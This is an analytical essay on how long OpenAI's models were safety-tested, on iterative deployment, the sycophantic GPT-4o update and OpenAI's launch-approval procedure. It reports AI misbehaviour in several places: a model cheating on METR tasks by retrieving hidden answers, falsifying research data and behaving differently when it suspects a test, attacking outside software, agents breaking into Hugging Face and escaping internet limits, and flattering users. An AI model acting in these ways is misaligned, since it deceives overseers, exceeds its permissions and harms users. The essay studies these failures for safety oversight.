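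METR, an outside evaluator, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, far longer than the days described in the newspaper report. OpenAI may have allowed more time after the criticism, or it may have given some evaluators more time than others. METR's task was narrow and did not include assessing GPT-5's alignment, its ability to persuade or the risk of misuse. Four weeks is a reasonable time to assess some of the risks, but METR's statement doesn't show how much of it remained once the final version was ready.

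### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Neither OpenAI nor METR states how long outside evaluators had with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the American government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners in a preview that began on 26 June 2026, and continued testing while the partners used them. Sol became available to the public on 9 July, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* on the business site Enterprise DNA. If that date is right, the preview added 13 days of testing before the public launch. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but complained that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

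METR's work on Sol shows that more time doesn't always produce a clearer answer. Sol cheated on the software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by digging out hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide what to do with the cheating attempts:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Length of task Sol completes half the time | Range of uncertainty |
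|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. An extra week with the same tasks would have produced more cheating to classify. METR needed better tasks. To judge whether a model is hiding bad behaviour, it also needed deeper access to OpenAI's internal systems, which it thinks a traditional test before launch can't provide. Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It understood OpenAI's review as a check for secrets and did not change its conclusions because of it.

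OpenAI stated the exact length of one safety-testing window for Astra. Apollo Research had three days in all, including two with fast access to a near-final version that showed its reasoning. In that time, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with an explanation of the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing.

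Apollo concluded that these low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because its time was limited and a model may behave better than usual when its reasoning identifies a possible test. Astra's reasoning did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo's fast tools let it run a single task 30,000 times, but it did not have time to work out what the results meant.

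The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercise was fake. The institute couldn't tell how far this explained the attacks, and was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI published the card on launch day. OpenAI responded to this kind of doubt by adding a second layer of protection. It now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes a lot of computing power.

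OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections, so it would be unfair to conclude from Apollo's three days that the company rushed Astra. It also paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing. Staff now have to run alignment tests before colleagues may use such a model inside the company, so some of the testing happens much earlier.

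OpenAI spent weeks on its own safeguards but gave Apollo three days. The reason is unclear. Apollo may have needed the nearly final version, which existed only near the end, or OpenAI may have considered its own tests more important. Either way, the final stage was hurried. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that a new wave of red teaming was under way, and it released the model two days later. On 22 September it corrected some health scores in the card because staff had set up the tests wrongly. The full card reports Apollo's three days, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published with the model, does not mention them.

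In the table below, "confirmed" means that OpenAI or the evaluator stated the testing period under its own name. The other entries come from unnamed people or a secondary source.

| Model | What the time was for | Length | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Safety testing in general | Six months | Reported, in City AM's summary of the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risks | One week | Reported; an unnamed OpenAI representative agreed |
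| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teaming | Early March to late June, with the launch in between | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| New models, early 2025 | Evaluation by staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week | Reported, from eight unnamed sources |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Access for METR | Four weeks before release | Confirmed by METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Limited preview, with testing continuing | 13 days | OpenAI confirmed the start; Enterprise DNA reported the end |
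| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Access for outside evaluators | Not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Access for Apollo Research | Three days | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Delay to strengthen safeguards | "Several weeks" | Confirmed by OpenAI, without exact dates |

Outside evaluators did not get a fixed amount of testing time. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, and a year later Apollo had three days with a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous. The rows measure different things, so they can't show a steady decline.

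### How Leike and French-Owen could both be right

When Leike resigned, days after the GPT-4o launch, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research, and wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. French-Owen, who joined the month Leike left, wrote on calv.info in July 2025 that safety was "more of a thing" than people might guess from reading Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, or LessWrong, a forum where many critics of the AI companies write.

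Leike and French-Owen disagree largely because they are describing different kinds of safety work. Leike's superalignment research might take years and needs many GPUs, while French-Owen mostly saw people working on practical dangers such as abuse and self-harm. French-Owen knew of colleagues who worked on longer-term dangers, but wrote that "it's not the focus". That is close to Leike's complaint, though French-Owen seems not to mind. He was impressed by the number of people working on safety, while Leike was talking about priority and computing power. Both accounts can be true, because a company can hire many safety staff and still give its long-term research too few chips.

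The kinds of safety work also differ in how they fit a launch. Staff who build abuse filters can improve them after every release by learning from what users do. Research on controlling future systems has no launch date and is easy to postpone, because the harm it guards against is years away and a manager short of GPUs can find more urgent uses for them.

Leike's remark was about processes as well as research, and French-Owen's essay doesn't contradict him on processes because it doesn't discuss how many days testers had. French-Owen could have seen a large, busy safety department without knowing that its most important tests took place in one week. The events of May 2024 support Leike on this, at least for that launch. French-Owen also complains that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished and says the company should do more to get it out. If he is right, outsiders underestimate the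 amount of work, and the company could correct them by publishing more of it.

When Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this, and he treated whether the laboratories would be ready in time as a separate question. His point concerns years of preparation, so longer testing before each launch would help only a little.

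### Culture, competition or faster tools

OpenAI attributes its shorter safety tests to faster tools, and that is partly right. Its 700,000 hours of automated attacks would have taken 80 years on a single A100 chip, but they take about three days on 10,000. No team of people could search as widely in any time a company would accept, so a short test in 2026 may find more than a long one did in 2023.

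But the tools speed up running tests much more than designing them and interpreting the results, and that work is getting harder. Sol's cheating spoiled METR's measurement, and Astra's suspicion that it was in a test spoiled Apollo's. Several older tests have also become too easy. OpenAI replaced part of its self-improvement suite for GPT-5.6 because models were reaching the top of the scale, and somebody has to design each replacement. Faster tools would justify a shorter testing window if models were still as easy to test as they used to be, but these results suggest that they aren't.

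Competition also matters. French-Owen writes that staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely, felt pressure to launch a coding agent as rival tools spread, and worked through a Codex sprint in which "every week counted". Adler wrote in January 2025 that no lab had solved alignment and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. But every leading company faces this pressure, and the reports about OpenAI don't compare its testing windows with those of Anthropic and Google, so they don't show how much of the problem is peculiar to OpenAI.

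OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o, so the best-documented case of rushed safety testing came from the habit of fixing a date first and fitting the work to it, not from staff choosing their own projects. Engineers can usually meet a date by leaving out a feature or hiding it behind a flag. Safety tests come last, so they get less time when training overruns. A bottom-up company may make this worse if no central schedule reserves time for testing, but a company with strict planning can also run late.

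OpenAI does not always fit safety testing around the launch date. It delayed Astra despite fierce competition, after deciding that the model might reach the Critical level in its framework, which then required stronger protections during development and before release. For GPT-5.6, the extra time came from the government. Something other than the launch team's own judgement lengthened both schedules. GPT-4o had no such delay, and the safety staff planned around its launch date and had a substitute model ready.

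Outsiders could judge these explanations much better if each system card listed the date each tester received the final model. OpenAI publishes the average number of characters in Astra's answers to health questions, so it could presumably publish these dates too.

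## Releasing early and fixing problems afterwards

Brief testing before a launch is less of a problem if the company can soon find faults and easily fix them. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends on this idea, which Robinson attacked in his resignation essay.

### The case OpenAI makes

OpenAI published its fullest account of the reasoning behind early release in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, in a jump from systems that could solve only toy problems to systems that could change the world. On that view, a lab could only practice for that one moment, and the safest approach was to treat every current system as more dangerous than it looked. OpenAI says this is why it at first declined to release GPT-2, a language model it built in 2019. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last,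 and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the one people are already using.

OpenAI expects real use to reveal misuse and faults that its staff did not think to test for. It wants to release improvements while they are small, so that society has time to adjust, and to give the public the benefits sooner. In an earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI also said that using its products had drawn people into the debate about AI, and that real use had led it to make its rules against abuse more precise.

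*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests did not cover, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is strong evidence that using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. But the model was only used internally, so the episode supports starting with a small group more than launching quickly to the public.

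OpenAI also sets limits on the policy. It accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it would test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release a tool the AI made while keeping the AI itself private. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a large concession, because the policy works only if the lessons carry over.

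The promise of time to adjust is harder to reconcile with how quickly OpenAI ships. Small steps give society that time only if they are far enough apart, and Astra followed Sol within ten weeks. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old software gains little from seeing Sol before Astra.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage, the former policy adviser, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and thought the document tilted the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about the history, because OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smaller versions first, which looks like a cautious form of iterative deployment. His worry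 about the burden of proof was hard to test against a policy document, but about seven weeks later OpenAI faced a decision of that kind.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI first explained the problem in a short post, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, and compared it to a good report on a server outage.

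OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. This time staff had added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal favoured agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

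Feedback from real use, which iterative deployment is meant to collect, had therefore helped cause the fault. OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch it.

| Check | What staff do | What it told them about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Run the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Results "generally looked good"; no test measured flattery |
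| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced colleagues talk to the model at length | Some disliked its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off; nobody named flattery |
| Safety evaluations | Look mainly for harm by malicious users, and test answers on subjects such as suicide | No test measured flattery |
| A/B test | Give the new model to a small number of users and compare it with the old one | Those users seemed to like it |

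OpenAI does red teaming and catastrophic-risk testing only for its most capable models and for products that bring new dangers, so a routine update like this one probably had neither.

Staff then had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few experienced colleagues. They launched because users in the trial had liked the model, and OpenAI now says this "was the wrong call". Brundage had feared much the same thing, that unproven doubts would not stop a release. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned the rule or the research into a test that could delay a launch.

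OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days of starting the rollout. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, about three and a half days after the rollout began, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation, which reduced the flattery at once. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

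The model still reached many people in those few days, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of them probably got some pleasant but useless praise. But restoring the old version could not undo the decision of anyone who had left a job or a marriage that weekend with the model's encouragement. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people took such advice.

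The case gives some support to both sides. Real use exposed the problem within three days. OpenAI also learned that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. A laboratory test could hardly have revealed that. But the A/B test also involved real use, and its results were misleading. A thumbs-up records whether someone enjoyed a reply, so a larger trial with the same buttons would have led to the same mistake with more confidence. Testers had given a better warning before the launch.

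OpenAI afterwards promised that flaws in a model's behaviour, including dishonesty and unreliability, could block a launch even when the figures looked good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce such updates in future and list their known limitations. If testers' doubts can block a launch, stopping a release takes less proof, at least when the concern is behaviour. The company kept its wider policy of releasing early and fixing problems afterwards, and still expects to discover subtle problems through use.

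### Robinson's argument, premise by premise

In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026), Robinson writes that new laws and specific rules are not enough and that people need to talk about culture, as quoted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva in *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. In passages Mint reproduces, he blames the "extreme confidence" of successful people, who assume they can solve problems as they come up.

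Robinson's case begins with the claim that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. This is almost true by definition, because a company that learns from faulty releases must have some. His examples are the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and a model that got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI would probably agree that some failures are inevitable, since it wrote after the flattery episode that its tests would never catch everything. Asianet Newsable adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those were attempts to escape a restriction, so we cannot tell from the total how often a model succeeded.

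Robinson also argues that the failures will grow as the systems become more capable. He asks readers to imagine rogue agents that work like a team of hackers, never sleep and hold a hospital's computers to ransom. An agent with access to other computers can do more harm than a chatbot that only writes replies, but his argument holds only if safeguards improve more slowly than the models do. OpenAI is looking for safety methods that improve as models do, and says it has used o1's reasoning ability to make o1 safer. It concedes that nobody has yet proved this approach will work on systems more intelligent than people. The two sides may differ most on this question, and neither has much evidence about models that don't exist yet.

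The third premise is that some failures cannot be undone, so a company may not get a chance to learn from them. OpenAI agrees in principle, and its own list of possible harms runs from small setbacks to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Robinson thinks the company cannot tell how close such a failure is, because alignment remains unsolved and today's tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after release. Astra often suspected it was being tested, which makes this more believable. He concludes that "if this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over."

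He therefore wants laboratories to run like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He asks AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants a new science that can ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build systems much more capable than today's. He accepts that trial and error worked for chatbots but objects to keeping it as the products change.

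OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safety practices for present risks while preparing for future ones. According to Mint, it said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving live monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Its pauses in training are a fair answer to the charge that it only ever fixes problems afterwards, but a weaker one to the charge about its culture, because the main pauses came after its agents had already got out.

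Formosa Deportiva reports that some critics dismiss such warnings as unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. This objection applies best to forecasts. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in Time on the day of Robinson's essay that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone, and it is hard to say what evidence would change that number. Robinson's first premise is easy to check against events. His claim about irreversible failures is more open to the objection, since the only direct proof would be the disaster itself. Engineers have the same difficulty with reactor meltdowns, but they get round it by measuring how often pumps, valves and operators fail and working out how those failures might combine.

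### Whether nuclear power and aviation also learned from accidents

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI already cites other dangerous industries (aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles) as models for its layers of protection. These layers include training, monitoring and information security, and all of them would have to fail for an accident to happen. Robinson and his former employer therefore admire the same method but disagree about whether the company practises it.

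How much the layers protect depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in 20. If their failures are unrelated, about one request in 8,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that one time in 100, a single mistake, such as a bad update to code they share, switches them all off. Then about one request in 100 gets through, 80 times as many. Robinson's complaint about sprints is more serious on this reading, because a tired team that maintains all three layers and is working to one deadline can weaken several of them in the same week.

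An obvious reply to Robinson is that nuclear power and aviation learned a great deal from disasters. Two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a water tank. After two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977, airlines standardised their radio phrases and trained crews to question a captain. American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If those industries had refused all trial and error, they would be less safe today.

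The reply is good, but it needs qualifying. An air crash is terrible for the people on board and anyone beneath, but everyone else can learn from it. At Three Mile Island, a strong containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, so the industry learned its lesson with fairly little harm. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building, and people still cannot live in much of the surrounding area. These accidents therefore support learning from failure when a working barrier is already in place. OpenAI's trial of the long-task model came close to meeting this condition, because it had few users and could be stopped. The Hugging Face attack did not, because the agents broke out of the environment that should have contained them.

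The comparison also has limits that weaken Robinson's argument. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor core will produce after it shuts down and buy pumps to match, but nobody can inspect a model's parameters and calculate whether it will deceive its users. OpenAI could therefore adopt aviation's checklists and still not know what to check. Robinson seems to recognise this, since he asks for new science as well as borrowed expertise.

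OpenAI's strongest argument for small steps is that slow planning has drawbacks too. If a laboratory released one model every three years, the public would get three years of progress all at once, and staff would go three years without seeing how people misused the previous model. A nuclear plant avoids this problem because its design hardly changes once it is running.

### What software teams have learned about speed

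Software engineers have debated a similar question for more than a decade, and they have plenty of data, which the AI laboratories lack. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, grew out of surveys that began in 2013. At the time, many companies updated their software about once a year, in large, nerve-racking releases. The early research found that some teams deployed several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, more frequent changes. Small changes are easier to check, and when one goes wrong, engineers have fewer places to look for the cause.

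DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. It measured throughput by how often a team deploys, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measured instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share made only because something had broken.

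DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". Its researchers sorted the respondents into seven groups, and the two best, nearly 40 per cent of the sample, were better than average on both measures. Another group, 10 per cent of the sample, was poor on both. Many teams are therefore both fast and reliable, but the survey results cannot prove that speed made them reliable, because well-run teams may be good at everything. Another 15 per cent of respondents were in a group that delivered slowly but very reliably, which suggests that slow delivery isn't necessarily a sign of a bad team.

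The evidence on AI tools is less comforting for a company like OpenAI. In DORA's 2024 survey, teams that used more AI had lower throughput and lower stability. By 2025 the effect on throughput had turned positive, and TechTarget's *Google DORA* describes the earlier bottleneck as resolved, but instability had not improved. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability. Harvey (2025) writes in his review of the year, *DORA 2025*, that AI improves throughput "but often at the cost of stability". Google runs DORA and sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the instability.

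DORA's researchers think teams have adapted to the speed of AI before upgrading the systems that should catch its mistakes. Their 2026 report on the financial return from AI, which Google summarised in June, describes an early dip in productivity and stability at many organisations that adopt AI, according to the Japanese technology site @IT in *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). People need time to learn the tools and to check much more code, and testing and approval become the bottleneck. DORA considers the dip normal and advises companies to budget for it. OpenAI's engineers also found that testing and approval became the bottleneck.

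The flattering GPT-4o update came from a pattern of fairly infrequent, bulky releases, which DORA's researchers warn against. GPT-4o had five major updates in under a year, or about one every ten weeks, while three-quarters of DORA's respondents deploy at least once a month. Each update also combined many changes, and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the flattery. Releasing the changes one at a time might have shown staff which of them encouraged it, but every version would have needed its own training and tests.

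None of DORA's measures covers a failure that a team can't repair. In the survey, a failed deployment is one that engineers roll back or patch, and the worst ones take longer to fix. Assuming that failures can be repaired is sensible for an online shop, but Robinson's argument is about the ones that can't be.

### When speed reduces the harm and when it adds to it

A simple formula puts the two arguments together:

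expected harm = launches × chance of failure × (harm per day × days to detect and fix + harm that cannot be undone)

DORA's research covers the number of launches, the chance that one fails and the time it takes to fix a failure. Robinson worries mainly about the time to fix a failure. The example below uses two imaginary companies and invented numbers, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Slow company | Fast company |
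|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 4 | 40 |
| Chance that a launch fails | 20% | 5% |
| Expected failures a year | 0.8 | 2 |
| Harm per day while a fault lasts | 10 | 10 |
| Days to detect and fix it | 10 | 2 |

The fast company makes smaller changes, so each launch is safer and it finds faults sooner, but it still has more failures in total. If engineers can repair all the damage, the slow company's expected harm is 0.8 × 10 × 10, or 80 units a year, and the fast company's is 2 × 10 × 2, or 40. The fast company's advantage shrinks if each failure also leaves some permanent harm.

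| Permanent harm from each failure | Slow company's yearly total | Fast company's yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 | 96 | 80 |
| About 33 | About 107 | About 107 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 2,040 |

The fast and slow companies do equal harm when the permanent harm from a failure equals a little over three days of ordinary harm. Above that, the slow company is safer. If each failure does 1,000 units of permanent harm, repair time hardly matters, because even instant repairs would cut the fast company's total of 2,040 units by only 40. Nearly all the harm then depends on the number of failures.

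Shipping fast can still come out ahead at that level if it makes each launch much safer. The fast company would need a failure rate below about 2 per cent to match the slow one, and at 1.5 per cent its total would fall to 612. Careful engineering might achieve that for crashes and slow pages. Nobody knows whether it can do so for dangerous behaviour in a model, because nobody has a reliable count of such failures. DORA's finding about AI suggests the failure rate could rise instead. If coding agents doubled the fast company's rate to 10 per cent, it would lose its whole advantage even with no permanent harm.

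OpenAI's best answer is that it learns from its failures. Suppose permanent harm is 1,000 units, the fast company learns enough in its first year to cut its failure rate from 5 per cent to 1.5, and the slow company learns nothing. The fast company causes 2,040 units of harm in the first year and 612 in each later year, while the slow company causes 880 every year. The fast company's cumulative total falls below the slow company's in the sixth year. Learning can therefore justify early failures that do lasting harm, as long as everyone survives to benefit. But this kind of average treats a catastrophe as just a large number, so it is a poor guide to risk when a single failure could end the learning.

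The permanent harm also depends on who has access. The damage from flattery grew with the number of users, so releasing the update to 1 per cent of them for a week would have prevented most of it, as long as staff were looking for the right signs. But one malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster with a model that helps make biological weapons, so choosing users carefully reduces that danger much more than limiting their number. This supports OpenAI's plan to limit its riskiest models to trusted users, but it also makes gradual release to the general public a weak safeguard against the worst misuse.

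The formula counts launches, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any launch. For models that can operate other computers, the first term should also include each training run or test with a possible route to the internet. OpenAI runs far more of those than public releases, and it can't withdraw what an agent has already sent to someone else's server.

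## Who can delay or stop a launch

An agent can do harm during a test or training run, before launch, so someone at OpenAI has to be able to stop those too. Formally, that power belongs to the chief executive, who takes advice from an internal committee. In 2026 OpenAI held back or halted work on its strongest models at least six times. It gave reasons for most of these decisions, but its announcements don't name the person or committee that made them.

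### The written procedure

The rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on Californian and European law and still called the Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the Framework, but its *Safety* newsroom posts from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

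The procedure covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It applies to every new frontier model, to agents that go well beyond earlier ones, and to large changes in how people can use an existing model. It doesn't apply to a routine update unless the update might plausibly cross a danger threshold, so it probably didn't cover the flattering version of GPT-4o. A model that falls under the Framework goes through six steps.

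1. Staff run automated tests, each with a warning score that they fixed beforehand, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached the High or Critical level, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists each way the harm could come about, the protection against it, how well the protection works, and the risk that remains.
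4. The group recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one.

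The advisers have little independence. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leaders can also decide without the group, which, according to the Framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". When the group asks for changes, it tries to make them as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the same arrangement, in which internal safety leaders give guidance and leadership decides.

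This design has advantages, since one identifiable person answers for each launch and a committee can't block a decision by failing to meet. But the executive with the strongest commercial interest in a launch also chooses the people who advise on its dangers. Only the board can overrule that executive, and the Framework doesn't require leaders to show the board a decision before they act on it. The board might therefore reverse a decision only after users already have the model.

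Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They can also report a suspected breach of the rules, which OpenAI promises to investigate. The rules give them no power to delay a launch, although engineers at OpenAI can start a product without permission.

Responsibility for the first step, measurement, has been unsettled. The 2023 version of the Framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the advisory group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that OpenAI moved the team's head to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head who would run the tests, set the thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE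 (2025). By August 2026 OpenAI was denying a report that it had disbanded the team. The second version of the Framework doesn't specify which team does the measuring.

The second version also lets OpenAI release a model rated High if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule scored a model with its safeguards on. Experts were divided over it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic, calls the new version clearly better but "not much of a commitment", since OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

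### When a rival releases a risky model

The Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

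OpenAI argues that if anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, refusing the same request in ChatGPT protects few people and inconveniences honest customers. But staying more protective than a rival is a low bar. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 dangerous requests in 100 and the rival's stopped 20, OpenAI could drop to 30 and still be more protective. The only real barrier would then be OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk hadn't grown.

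Rivals' models can also influence a decision without any public announcement. When the advisory group assesses an ordinary launch, it considers the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already released. So far, the published decisions have tightened safeguards, and OpenAI's posts about Astra in August and September 2026 mention no adjustment for competitors.

### The Deployment Safety Board

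An earlier arrangement shows how such rules can fail. Before the Safety Advisory Group existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. In June 2024, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, but later confirmed that it had.

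The second reported breach appears in a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, which the paper excerpted in 2025. According to the extract, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. The account relies on people who were in dispute with Altman, and he may have been honestly mistaken about the approvals.

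In both stories, nobody brought the question to the safety board, so it had no chance to object. There is less need for such evasion under the current Framework, because leaders can openly overrule their advisers. OpenAI also promises in the Framework to keep a written record of the advisory group's decisions and reasons. Neither provision helps if staff wrongly decide that a launch falls outside the rules, although the group has the final say when somebody raises a doubt.

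### Six stops in 2026

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | The model got round restrictions and posted its work publicly | Not stated; limited use had resumed several weeks before 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The July breach of Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Tests that couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
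| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The breach, and higher standards for training | Until 28 August; start not stated |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal safety tests, according to press reports | No release date announced with the reports |

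The stop on Astra is the clearest case of the procedure working as OpenAI intended. Staff tested the model over a few days. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the Framework required the slowdown. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* called it a meaningful choice to use the rules to slow a model rather than merely document the risk.

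OpenAI followed the spirit of its rules more closely than the letter. It had committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached that level. But some Astra training continued under the new controls, and in mid-August the company was still rewriting the Framework. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could reply that its August posts did specify the safeguards, but it had written the standard and applied it to its own model within about four weeks, under pressure to release.

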